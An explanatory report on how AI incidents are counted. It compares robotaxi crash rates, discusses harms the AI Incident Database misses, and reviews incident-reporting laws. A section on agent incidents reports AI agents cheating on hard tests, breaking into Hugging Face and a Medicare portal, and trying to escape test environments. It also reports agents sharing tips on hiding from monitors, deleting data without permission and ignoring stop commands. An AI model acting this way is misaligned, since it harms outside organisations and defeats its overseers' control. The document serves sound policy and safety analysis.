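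Tesla has occasionally disclosed how far its Robotaxis have driven. TechSpot compared an early figure of about 250,000 miles with four reported crashes, a rate of 16 per million miles. Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* based its claim on later data, which included nine crashes.

That may be right, but the evidence is weak. With only four crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 41 per million miles. Electrek's nine include a collision with an animal and a bump while reversing at 6 mph, which many drivers wouldn't report to the police.

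It is fairer to compare Tesla's 16 crashes per million miles with Waymo's rate before Teoh and colleagues removed the minor crashes, about 7.4. Tesla's rate is roughly double that, even though its service began under the newer rules that exempt the most trivial damage. The monitors have presumably prevented some crashes, so the software alone would probably do worse. This is a reason for concern about Tesla's robotaxis, but there have been too few crashes to prove that they are more dangerous than Waymo's.

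Comparisons with human drivers can also be misleading. Waymo puts the national rate for 2022 at 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Robotaxi companies count each of their own vehicles that crashes, so their figures should be compared with the 3.3. Using the 1.9 makes robotaxis look about 70% worse relative to human drivers than they are.

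Tesla could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing its crash descriptions, but it redacts them. As a result, nobody outside the company can separate serious crashes from minor ones the way Teoh and colleagues did for Waymo.

The evidence on Tesla's driver assistance is even harder to interpret. Millions of miles with Autopilot don't show what the software would do alone, since a driver can take over just before a crash. Drivers also choose when to switch it on, possibly on easier roads. But the system may also make people worse drivers. IIHS warns that supervising a car is monotonous, attention drifts, and many people trust the technology too much.

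NHTSA's rules sensibly count a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, but calculating a crash rate also requires the miles people drove with the system on, by type of road. Individual cases can't replace that data. In Incident 1552, a Tesla driver reportedly said that driver assistance was on during a fatal crash at a home in Texas. Even if it was, investigators would still have to determine whether the system, the driver or both caused the crash.

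### Robots outside the road

Most other robots have individual incident reports but no incident rates. In March 2026, a Serve Robotics delivery robot reportedly crashed into a bus shelter in Chicago after failing to detect the glass (Incident 1567). Two days later, a delivery robot from another company, Coco, reportedly hit a bus shelter in the same city (Incident 1568). The two crashes suggest that glass may be a common problem for these machines, but working out whether such crashes happen once in a thousand deliveries or once in a million would require the companies' trip numbers.

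Humanoid robots are newer, so their safety record is shorter. In June 2026 a robot, probably a Unitree G1, reportedly kicked a boy during a public demonstration in Xinjiang, China (Incident 1536). A delivery robot can often avoid harm by stopping, but a two-legged robot may fall over if it loses power, so people need to keep their distance. Few members of the public have been near a humanoid robot so far, so the number of incidents would be low even if the risk were high.

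Factory robots have a much longer history than self-driving cars. Larry Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, found 41 robot-related deaths at American workplaces from 1992 to 2017. Most of these robots were stationary, and many stationary robots repeat a fixed program, so few of the deaths would count as AI incidents. In a well-known case in 2015, a robot at a Volkswagen plant in Germany crushed a worker to death while he was helping to install it. Factories usually fence robots off to keep people safe, and the danger is greatest when someone has to go inside the fence.

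In surgery, AI may guide the surgeon without moving anything itself. The TruDi system shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Incident 1528 is an allegation that it contributed to a patient's stroke during a sinus operation in May 2023. An error of a few millimeters can be disastrous because a major artery to the brain runs close to the sinuses. But strokes and injured arteries were known risks of sinus surgery long before AI. A single lawsuit can't show whether the AI features increase that risk. That would require comparing the number of injuries per operation with and without them.

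### How severe are the incidents?

Severity is the hardest of the three quantities to measure. In the first set of 100 incidents that CSET labelled, annotators rated 46 "negligible". The AI Incident Database lists another 19 as minor, 12 as moderate, 6 as severe and 16 as unclear, so at most one can have had the top rating, "critical". People died in 8 of the 100 incidents, so at least one fatal incident must have been rated below "severe" or left as unclear. The "severe" level covers a small number of people who "were or were almost gravely injured or killed", so a near miss and a fatal crash can get the same rating.

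The larger set of ratings comes from MIT's classifier. Its scale covers 13 types of harm, such as physical harm, property damage and financial loss, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, the first ten types come from CSET's work, and MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge and beliefs) and child sexual exploitation. The scale applies to single incidents, so it can't capture harm that builds up over many events, such as job losses.

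Readers can filter incidents in the MIT AI Risk Repository by severity and by the purpose of the AI system, so it should be possible to tabulate severity by kind of system. Such a table would be very useful for testing the claim about software and robots, but MIT's written findings don't include one.

The "negligible" level in such a table also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a deepfake scam would count as negligible physical harm. Averaging the levels wouldn't work, because a catastrophic harm is more than five times as bad as a negligible one. Calculating expected harm requires a common unit, such as dollars or years of healthy life, and choosing one means deciding how a nude deepfake of a teenager compares with a broken leg.

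Crash data at least record injuries. In Teoh and colleagues' 64 driverless Waymo crashes, 43 caused no injury, 11 a minor one, 1 a moderate one and 2 a serious one, with 7 of unknown severity. Other signs of severity, such as towing, are less reliable. Among the crashes Jang studied, only the automated car was towed in 791, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. Owners of automated cars send a tow truck whenever a car can't resume driving itself, perhaps because of one broken sensor, so the automated cars weren't necessarily more badly damaged.

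### Why is there no such rate for chatbots?

Paligo's figures give about 60 incidents for ChatGPT, which has more than a billion weekly users. That is fewer than one incident for every 16 million weekly users, but the rate is almost meaningless because the 60 are mostly cases that reached the news over several years. Researchers can check news-based counts of car incidents against compulsory crash reports, and the two match poorly. No regulator publishes a comparable list of chatbot harms.

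The number of users is also a crude measure of exposure, because it counts someone who asks for a pasta recipe the same as someone who discusses suicide with a chatbot every night and may be in far more danger. A useful rate would count harms per conversation of a particular kind, but only chatbot companies have those records. Researchers have measured how often chatbots give wrong answers, and OpenAI has estimated how many users show signs of distress, but neither figure measures how many people chatbots have harmed.

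Even with full records, many cases would be hard to count, because a person who follows bad medical advice may get sick weeks later and never connect the illness to the advice.

Chatbots also lack an obvious benchmark. Waymo's 1.28 crashes per million miles can be compared with 4.06 for human drivers. A person using a chatbot might otherwise have turned to a doctor, a search engine, a friend or nobody at all, and the chatbot's risk could look high or low depending on which.

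Abraham and colleagues ran into the same problem with deepfakes. No one knows how many people make them, so the researchers used the number of "stars" (public bookmarks) that eight deepfake programs had received on the code-sharing site GitHub, and gave older stars less weight. They found a lasting rise in reported incidents from March 2022, beyond what the growth in stars and web searches would explain. A star doesn't show whether someone made one video or ten thousand, so they treat the result as evidence about patterns of reporting, not as a rate of harm.

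## Which harms never reach the database?

Most of the harm that AI does is never recorded in the database. A harm is most likely to be missed when it leaves no crash scene, lawsuit or news story, and software probably does more of this harm than vehicles and robots do. The database therefore tends to understate software's lead, although nobody can say by how much. The best recent example is AI agents, which act on files, accounts or other software instead of only answering in text. In 2026 the public learned of many agent incidents that had gone unreported for months.

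### From a harm to an incident ID

A harm enters the AI Incident Database only after four steps. Someone must notice the harm and connect it to AI. A journalist, a court or a company must publish an account of it. Someone must submit that account, or an editor must find it. Finally, an editor must accept it as an incident.

Many harms never reach the database because the people affected don't know about them or don't know that AI was involved. A cyclist hit by a robotaxi knows what happened, but a job applicant rejected by software may never learn that software played a part. Incident 1575, for example, concerns hiring tools from Eightfold AI that allegedly scored applicants in secret. A woman who never sees an advertisement for a lumber job can't report that Facebook showed it to men instead.

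Journalists then choose the cases that make good stories. An ordinary car that burns after driving over a firework gets little attention, but when a Waymo robotaxi reportedly did so in San Francisco, the fire became Incident 1583. In Incident 1542, an AI agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of a director of AI alignment at Meta, despite commands to stop. Alignment is the field concerned with keeping AI systems under control. If the emails had belonged to an accountant, the incident would probably have gone unreported.

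Atherton told Booth that journalists cover only some real incidents and that only some of the coverage reaches the database. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, only 96 named people had submitted the database's roughly 3,300 reports, which came from about 1,200 websites.

The losses at each step multiply:

$$\text{entries} = \text{harms} \times p_{\text{noticed}} \times p_{\text{published}} \times p_{\text{submitted}} \times p_{\text{accepted}}$$

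Each $p$ is the share of cases that survive that step. With invented numbers, two kinds of harm might fare like this:

| Cases left after each step | Robotaxi injuries | Harmful medical answers from a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| All harms | 100 | 100,000 |
| Noticed and connected to AI | 100 | 1,000 |
| Published | 40 | 10 |
| Submitted or found | 20 | 5 |
| Accepted | 18 | 4 |

The chatbot causes harm 1,000 times as often as the robotaxi but has less than a quarter as many entries in the database. Nearly all of this distortion comes from the first two steps, before an editor sees anything, so adding editors would help less than one might hope.

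The same steps also skew the counts within software. Fake videos of politicians are made for the public, and fact-checkers look for them as part of their job, but no fact-checker looks for the bad advice a chatbot gives a private person. This difference could explain part of why recent batches include more deepfake incidents than chatbot incidents.

### How one editor's research changes the shares

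Atherton's search of the Kosovo press added 15 incidents to the batch for May to July 2026. Fourteen of them went into the group for political fakes and influence operations. The search roughly doubled that group's share of the batch, from 11 of 133 incidents (8%) to 25 of 148 (17%).

The previous batch shows the same effect on scams. Atherton was then searching news and fact-checking sites across southeastern Europe, and at least nine of the scams came from that region. Scams make up 20% of the batch, but would make up 13% without those nine.

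Incidents with physical systems rose from 7 of 109 (6%) in the first batch to 18 of 148 (12%) in the second. This increase doesn't show that robots and self-driving cars became more dangerous in the spring of 2026, since at least 13 of the 18 events happened before May, two of them in 2023. Ten of the 18 have IDs between 1536 and 1547, which suggests that Atherton worked through a backlog of them all at once. Atherton says the clusters of incidents involving autonomous vehicles, Kosovo and chatbot harms partly reflect what the database's staff were researching at the time.

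These searches improve the record by adding incidents that international news had missed. Kosovo has fewer than two million people, so a similar search of local news in a much larger country would probably turn up many more incidents that are still missing from the record.

A single search has less effect on the database as a whole. If Atherton had added the 15 Kosovo incidents before Paligo's count, and all of them were software-only, software's share would have risen from 49% to 49.5%. But more than half of all incidents came from Atherton, so the combined effect of choosing what to search for could be large. It's impossible to tell whether those choices raised or lowered software's share overall, because searching for deepfakes in Kosovo adds software incidents, while searching for robotaxis adds machine incidents.

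### One entry for thousands of harms

When a widely used system repeats the same failure, editors have to decide whether to count it as one incident or thousands. Paeth and colleagues call this problem "multiplicity".

A single entry in the database can cover much more harm than another. Two delivery robots reportedly hit bus shelters in Chicago two days apart, and each crash has its own ID. Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, but all of those bans share one ID, so they count as one incident while the crashes count as two.

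If the editors had given each banned user an ID and Paligo had included them all, the total would have been about 9,406 incidents instead of 1,406, with 8,689 software-only incidents instead of 689. A single fault at one company would have raised software's share from 49% to 92%.

That figure would be misleading too, because a wrongful ban is usually much less serious than a crash. But serious harm can also repeat. Mengesha and colleagues' estimate for chatbots and self-harm works out to roughly 800 to 9,000 harmful conversations per incident ID.

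Harms caused by machines are also grouped together. Incident 711 covers a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. Paeth and colleagues explain that reports on such crashes often lack the technical details needed to tell them apart, so the database groups them. But a robot can cause only one crash at a time, whereas a faulty update to a chatbot or a moderation system can reach millions of people within a day. Grouping therefore hides more software harms than machine harms, at least by number.

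### Harms without a date

Some harms are spread so thinly that no single event stands out. Paeth and colleagues discuss Incident 348, in which YouTube reportedly recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. It isn't clear that any one viewer was harmed, but the recommendations may have gradually harmed the country's politics.

An example with invented numbers shows why such harm is so hard to record. Suppose 20 million teenagers use a video feed, and it raises the share with serious depression from 5% to 5.1%. The feed has then caused 20,000 of 1,020,000 cases, but nobody can tell which ones. The chance that the feed caused any one user's depression is about 2%, which is far too low for a newspaper story or a successful lawsuit.

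A feed that seriously harmed 20,000 people would get one entry in the database if a researcher published a study of it, and otherwise might get none. If a delivery robot broke the ankles of 20 people, journalists would have 20 places, dates and names to report, so the robot would get more entries than the feed.

The dates of a harm can be unclear even when its victims are known. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which brought down the government, an algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse families of fraud. Paeth and colleagues point out that nobody knows exactly when the faulty parts of the system came into use. It is just as unclear when the harm ends, because many children went into foster care and families were left with severe debts. The editors could have given each family its own ID, but they recorded the whole scandal as Incident 101.

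Mylius, who built MIT's classifier, made a point similar to Booth's about privacy, the erosion of rights and misinformation. Each event looks minor, but together they may do significant harm.

The OECD's monitor has the same difficulty. Its entry *AI Chatbots Reinforce Harmful Behaviors and Ignore Commands* covers several studies of chatbots that approve of whatever their users do, even when it's harmful or illegal, as well as agents that delete files without permission. The monitor therefore counts an unknown but surely enormous number of conversations as a single entry.

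Vehicles and robots can also do diffuse harm. A fleet of robotaxis might add a minute to everyone's commute, and no one would file a report. But most of their known harm comes from collisions, which happen at a specific time and place. Leaving out diffuse harm therefore understates software's share of the harm, probably most of all for recommendation systems.

### Why companies keep quiet

The companies that build and run AI systems see many harms that journalists miss. They have the logs, the user complaints and the engineers who can work out what went wrong. Yet they share very little of what they learn with the AI Incident Database, and McGregor argues that the main reason is legal.

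In the United States, people who sue over an injury or a defective product have to show that they were harmed. Before a trial, both sides must usually hand over relevant documents in a process called discovery. A company's own list of harms and their causes can therefore help the people suing it, and a more honest and detailed list helps them more.

The jury that found against Meta and Google had seen internal documents. After that verdict, a lawyer at an AI company could reasonably conclude that engineers should write down as little as possible about harm.

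Companies keep what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as bug reports, complaints and notes on flaws in a model. These serve some of the same purposes as incident reports without the company calling anything a harm. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. This could well make products safer, but outsiders couldn't count the incidents because the records would stay inside the company.

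In the longer run, McGregor wants AI to have the "blameless" reporting that aviation has, in which people admit mistakes because the purpose is to prevent the next one. That will be hard to build while the same admissions could cost a company millions of dollars in court.

Liability can't be the whole explanation for companies' silence, because they also fear embarrassment and losing customers. Liability can also lead to disclosure. The Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT are due to become public only because victims sued OpenAI and a judge ordered their release.

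Carmakers face lawsuits too, but they can't keep every crash quiet, because NHTSA requires them to report certain ones.

### Which agent incidents get recorded?

Atherton's two batches list 23 incidents under AI agents and cyber misuse. In many of them, people used AI to attack someone. At least nine involve agents that went wrong while doing assigned work.

Most of those nine have an obvious victim who found out quickly. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 misinterpreted a routine task and erased the data of PocketOS, a rental management platform. The outage lasted 30 hours, and both the company and its customers noticed. Other entries describe an agent that reportedly erased a user's entire drive and another that allegedly deleted 15 years of family photos.

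An agent that doesn't disrupt anything is much harder to catch. If it enters a website without permission, the owner may see only some odd traffic, which may not show that an AI was responsible. Often only the developer has a full record of what the agent did and why.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan warned in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), a year before the cases below, that existing reporting relies mostly on public information, which leaves out the agent's browsing history and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). Without these, an editor may know that an agent deleted a file but not whether it misunderstood an instruction, followed a hidden command from an attacker, or ignored a rule to finish its task.

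### The Hugging Face case and others like it

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced it had detected an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI then said its own models were responsible, as *OpenAI discloses more victims in rogue agent cyber incident* recounts. OpenAI had been testing the cyber abilities of these models, one of which was more capable than any it had released. A week later the company said there were a few other victims.

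OpenAI first treated the case mainly as a security problem. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company says it later understood that the models had turned to "misaligned strategies" to solve hard tasks. Hundreds of agents had coordinated and attacked Hugging Face to do better on the test, without any outside attacker telling them to. OpenAI calls it the most severe activity of its kind that it has found from its models.

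Anthropic later admitted similar incidents. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, both developers blamed small operational mistakes that had left agents with internet access, and tasks so hard that the agents resorted to cheating. An agent that can't solve a problem honestly may look for another way to pass, and if the test environment is connected to the internet, its search can extend to other people's computers.

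The table shows how six agent incidents came to light. Several details come from ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026).

| What happened | When | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent at Meta contributed to exposing sensitive data to unauthorized employees | March 2026 | News outlets cited an internal incident report |
| Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test | May 2026 | Google confirmed it after the Wall Street Journal asked |
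| Agents apparently linked to OpenAI made thousands of edits to a wiki | By June 2026 | Outside researchers reported it in September |
| An OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June 2026 | Australia's prime minister announced it in September |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | By July 2026 | Hugging Face announced it |
| Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions during a British government body's tests | From 26 July 2026 | The press and the government body published reports |

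In the first five cases, someone other than the developer either disclosed the incident first or prompted the company to confirm it. This fits McGregor's argument but doesn't prove it, since a company may also need weeks to find out what its agents did. Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three organizations during tests, but only after the Hugging Face case had made such incidents a public issue.

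In the Australian case, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the intrusion public about three months after it happened, following a call with Sam Altman, and said that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. The agency Services Australia runs the portal, which held totals for health spending and drug subsidies. The government said the agent reached no personal information, and OpenAI said its models had taken actions the company didn't intend.

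A company can have a full internal account of a harm while the public has none, as happened at Meta. Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* reports that an engineer used an in-house agent to help with a technical question on an internal forum, which led to a critical security incident. The database lists it as Incident 1471 because journalists learned of the internal report.

The people affected by an agent don't always know whom to blame. Fortune (2026) reported that agents had made more than 15,000 edits to one community wiki, where they shared tips on cheating and on hiding from human monitors. About half of the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, but the story became public only in September, when researchers traced the edits. Two days later, Fortune (2026) described similar activity on other sites, including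 a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Volunteers who delete strange edits are unlikely to think of reporting them as an AI incident.

### Were there really tens of thousands of incidents?

On 26 September 2026 the news site Axios published the largest number so far. Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating "tens of thousands" of incidents. That is many times the number in the AI Incident Database, but the two can't be compared directly because Axios used "incident" much more broadly.

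Its headline calls them security incidents, but the article describes them as cases in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. They include successful and failed attempts to get around safeguards, leave a closed test environment or avoid monitoring. They occurred both in real use and in tests, including tests in which the company deliberately tried to make the model misbehave. Most aren't known to have caused real-world harm.

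Axios doesn't say how many did cause harm, and neither company has published a total. Those "not known to have caused harm" may still have done so, because the investigations were unfinished and the sources expected the number to grow.

The number also means little without knowing how many tests were run. Mills notes that companies run their models through hundreds of thousands of tests, or more. If there were 20,000 incidents, the rate would be 4% over 500,000 runs but only 0.4% over 5 million. The only published rate Mills gives is for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to leave its test environment in 1.5% of runs. Anthropic stresses that these were adversarial experiments with tasks the model couldn't solve any other way, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower.

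Few of these tens of thousands would qualify for an incident ID. An agent that tries and fails to leave a closed test has harmed nobody. The attempt probably doesn't count as a near harm either, because the developer closed the environment as a safeguard against this. An agent that gets out and enters another company's systems clearly qualifies.

The number of outside organizations that OpenAI has warned is a better guide to harm beyond the company. According to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), the company started with cases in which its models may have bypassed security, disrupted an online service or otherwise negatively affected a website. It also counts "agent spam", its name for unwanted posts that an agent leaves on other people's sites. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue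 AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

These organizations weren't necessarily all harmed, because OpenAI included cases in which its models only "may have" got past a security control. Agents also posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online, but the number leaves out those users because it counts only organizations.

Paligo finished its count before any of these disclosures. Adding them would change its result very little or completely, depending on what counts as an incident:

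| Added to Paligo's 1,406 incidents | Software's share |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% |
| One ID for each of 100 organizations | 52% |
| One ID for each of 20,000 problematic actions | 97% |

The effect would be even smaller in practice, because the database's editors group agent incidents as they do other repeated harms. All 19 unsanctioned actions in the British tests are in Incident 1633, according to the AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page. Its *AI agent systems* page lists a suspected Chinese espionage campaign against roughly 30 targets as one incident with 34 reports. The late-July cases also arrived after the cutoff for Atherton's latest roundup, so they aren't among the 23 agent and cyber incidents above.

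### What the companies choose to publish

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI announced a voluntary system for disclosing misbehavior by its models. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports covering the previous six months. That is far fewer than the 100 warned organizations or the tens of thousands of actions under investigation. The reports may still be useful, because other developers can learn more from a detailed account of one failure than from a long list.

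A month later OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company rated two of them "critical" but neither discovered nor disclosed them until months after they happened. If so, companies' silence explains only part of the gap, because nobody can report an incident before it is found.

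Voluntary disclosure can also distort comparisons between companies. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, collected agent incidents from public documents and found 24 with enough detail to use. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards (the company's reports on its models) and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. METR believes most of the 24 occurred in real use, so companies sometimes publish more than lab results.

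A count by developer would attribute 88% of these incidents to Anthropic and none to companies that published nothing. METR's collection also includes two incidents that companies shared anonymously during an assessment in early 2026, so readers can't tell which developers they involve.

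## What do incident-reporting laws require, and would they give better numbers?

Only a few governments make companies report AI incidents, and their rules wouldn't settle whether software does more harm than machines. Most of the rules cover only disasters or a narrow set of systems, and governments don't publish most of the reports. Of four typical incidents, a robotaxi collision would reliably end up in a public count, but a chatbot's wrong answer about a refund, a suicide linked to a chatbot and a deepfake investment scam might not.

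### The rules as of December 2026

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that by November 2025 only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting requirements specific to general-purpose AI (systems such as ChatGPT that people use for many tasks). Two bills from June 2026 are before the U.S. House of Representatives. The *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (H.R. 9333, 2026) would set up voluntary reporting, and the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (H.R. 9477, 2026) would make some reports compulsory. Australia announced its own plan in November.

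| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread breaches | National authorities | No duty to publish |
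| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | The same kinds of serious incident | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office | No duty to publish |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier (most advanced) models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police | Yearly anonymized summary from 2027 |
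| China's generative AI rules | Service providers | Illegal content | Promptly | Government regulators | No duty to publish |
| H.R. 9477 (bill) | Developers the Commerce Department designates | Evading human control, unauthorized access, theft of a model, dangerous capabilities | 7 days | Commerce Secretary | Exempt from disclosure |
| H.R. 9333 (bill) | Volunteers | Flaws, whether or not they did harm | None | National database | Rules still to be written |
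| Australian plan | Frontier AI companies | Not yet defined | "Rapidly" | Government | Not yet decided |

High-risk systems under the EU's Article 73 include software for hiring, credit scoring and policing. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone the high-risk rules until December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 will therefore apply to few systems before those dates. The duty in Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for it, such as 10 days to report a death.

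California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers only very serious incidents. It applies to harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It also covers a stolen or uncontrolled model that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially raises the catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. The first yearly summary isn't due until 2027, so California has no figures to compare with the 1,406 incidents in Paligo's analysis. None of the other schemes appears to have published a count either.

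China's rule, which took effect in August 2023, requires providers to report illegal material that their systems generate and to give users a way to complain. Adding up those reports would show how much banned material companies found, including political speech, but not how many people it hurt.

H.R. 9477 addresses companies' fear that a record of harm will help the people suing them. Nobody could obtain a report through discovery or use it as evidence in a case against the developer that filed it. No government could use it to regulate or punish the developer, except for breaking the reporting rules. A victim could still sue using evidence from elsewhere. A developer that failed to report could be fined up to $2 million a day, so a report 30 days late could lead to fines of up to $60 million.

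The drawback is that H.R. 9477 would exempt the reports from freedom-of-information requests, so the government might get much better records without the public seeing them. LegiScan's tracking page for the bill, *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), lists one Republican sponsor and shows that the bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

H.R. 9333 is mainly about flaws. The office of Rep. Deborah Ross, the bill's lead sponsor, compares it with the National Vulnerability Database, where organizations look up known security holes in software. The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), which Ross offered two days after introducing the bill, defines a flaw as a condition or behavior that allows a breach of a safety or security policy, even if nobody was harmed. For incidents, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would only bring people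 together to consider a voluntary process and judge whether it was worth the cost. NIST would then have three years to report to Congress.

This would at least cost the government little. In *H.R. 9720, AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a 2024 predecessor would cost the government $3 million over five years. The estimate excludes the time companies would spend on reports.

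### Australia after the Medicare incident

The Australian plan is a response to the OpenAI agent that got into a Medicare statistics portal in June 2026. According to the AI Incident Database (Incident 1707), the agent was researching public spending on medicines. It reportedly got past repeated access blocks, opened nonpublic files and wrote files to an internal server.

On 10 November Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced legislation and a regulator for frontier AI companies. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the companies would have to notify the government of incidents quickly, allow independent evaluation of their models, and face significant penalties if they didn't comply.

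The review that Albanese released the same day is more cautious. Its third recommendation is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government accepted all 18 recommendations, but they create no duty and set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). New laws might start in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

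The government published the recommendations without the review's findings, so outsiders still can't read the official account of what went wrong. OpenAI may not have caused all the delays. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts showing delays and worries in Canberra.

### Which of the four incidents would anyone report?

The table assumes that the US bills pass as written and that each incident happens where the rule applies. It leaves out Australia, which hasn't yet defined what counts as an incident.

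| Incident | EU AI Act | SB 53 | H.R. 9477 | H.R. 9333 | Likely public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund answer | No | No | No | Perhaps, as a flaw | None, unless the customer sues or tells a journalist |
| Chatbot-linked suicide | Probably, to the AI Office | No | No | Perhaps, as a flaw | A lawsuit or news story |
| Deepfake investment scam | No | No | No | Unlikely | Fraud statistics |
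| Robotaxi collision | No | No | No | Perhaps, as a flaw | US crash data |

Air Canada's chatbot misled Jake Moffatt, costing him about C$650. A customer-service chatbot isn't a high-risk system under the EU's rules, and the loss is far too small for any of the compulsory schemes. An airline could voluntarily report the flaw under H.R. 9333, but that would add only one entry to a database, however many customers the chatbot had misled.

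The suicide is the hardest case to classify. A general chatbot isn't on the EU's high-risk list either, but its developer may have a duty under Article 55 if the model is capable enough. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes a death to which an AI system led "directly or indirectly", which seems broad enough to cover a suicide. But the developer makes the first judgment about that link, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. SB 53 wouldn't normally apply, because a terrible answer in an ordinary conversation doesn't involve the theft of a model or a loss of control over it.

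Another California law, SB 243, comes closer to producing a useful number. From July 2027, operators of companion chatbots must tell the state each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, and the state must publish the data. A rise in referrals could mean more users in distress, more users overall or chatbots getting better at recognizing distress. A referral also doesn't show whether the rest of the conversation was safe.

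The deepfake scam goes unreported under every scheme because the tool's maker is usually unknown, and a law can't make an unknown company report. In China, a provider that discovered its system had produced the fraudulent video would have to report it, but a scammer who runs an open-source model at home has no provider to report it. The victim will probably tell the bank or the police, so the loss may appear in fraud statistics, possibly without any mention of AI.

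Robotaxi operators in the United States report collisions to the road safety regulator, NHTSA, which publishes the data. The EU's AI Act leaves motor vehicles almost entirely to vehicle-safety law, so its incident-reporting rule, Article 73, wouldn't cover a similar collision there.

Vehicles would therefore look like the main source of AI harm in a total of all the compulsory reports available today, because they are the only one of these four with a working public count. The AI Incident Database has the opposite bias, since it records very few of the crashes reported to NHTSA.

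H.R. 9477 fits AI agents much better than it fits any of these four cases. One of its triggers is a model trying to gain unauthorized access to other systems, which would cover the Medicare intrusion. SB 53 probably wouldn't cover it, because nobody was hurt. H.R. 9477 exempts behavior that appears only in a test designed to provoke it. A developer might try to use this exemption for incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test, but the exemption seems too narrow to excuse an attack on a real company.

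### Starting with security incidents

McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, which are the easiest because security teams already have common names for flaws, people on call to receive reports and long experience deciding when to publish.

Some evidence suggests that reporting security incidents also reduces harm. Wei and Heim cite Kesari's 2023 study of US state data-breach laws. Where companies had to report breaches to the state attorney general, identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1%, possibly because the companies became more careful. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Closing that loophole cut data-breach complaints by 13.1%. A reporting law can therefore be worth having even if it never produces a good estimate of the total number of incidents.

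But starting with security would barely improve the comparison between chatbots and vehicles. Wei and Heim define a security incident as one in which outsiders compromise an AI system, and none of the four cases fits. The Medicare intrusion comes closest. It was a security incident for Services Australia, the agency that was broken into, but nobody had compromised OpenAI's model. Governments would have to decide whether to classify such incidents from the point of view of the victim or the AI developer.

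Security reporting has problems too. The United States has at least 45 requirements to report cyber incidents, spread across 22 federal agencies and sometimes overlapping, which makes the data hard to combine. A detailed public report of a weakness can also help attackers, so security agencies have good reason to withhold details that researchers need.

### A common form

In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework, essentially a standard form for describing an AI incident. Its 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, cover matters such as the harm, the people affected, the system and the sector. If governments and databases used the same form, analysts would not have to guess from keywords whether an incident involved a robot or a website, as Paligo apparently did for most of its 1,406 incidents.

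The form would improve the labels without changing which incidents people report. A French regulator and a Californian one could fill it in the same way and still have totals they couldn't compare, because one had received reports of every serious injury and the other only of catastrophes. Wei and Heim also expect that getting companies to adopt such standards could be difficult. A longer form makes adoption harder, since people are less willing to file reports that take a lot of work.

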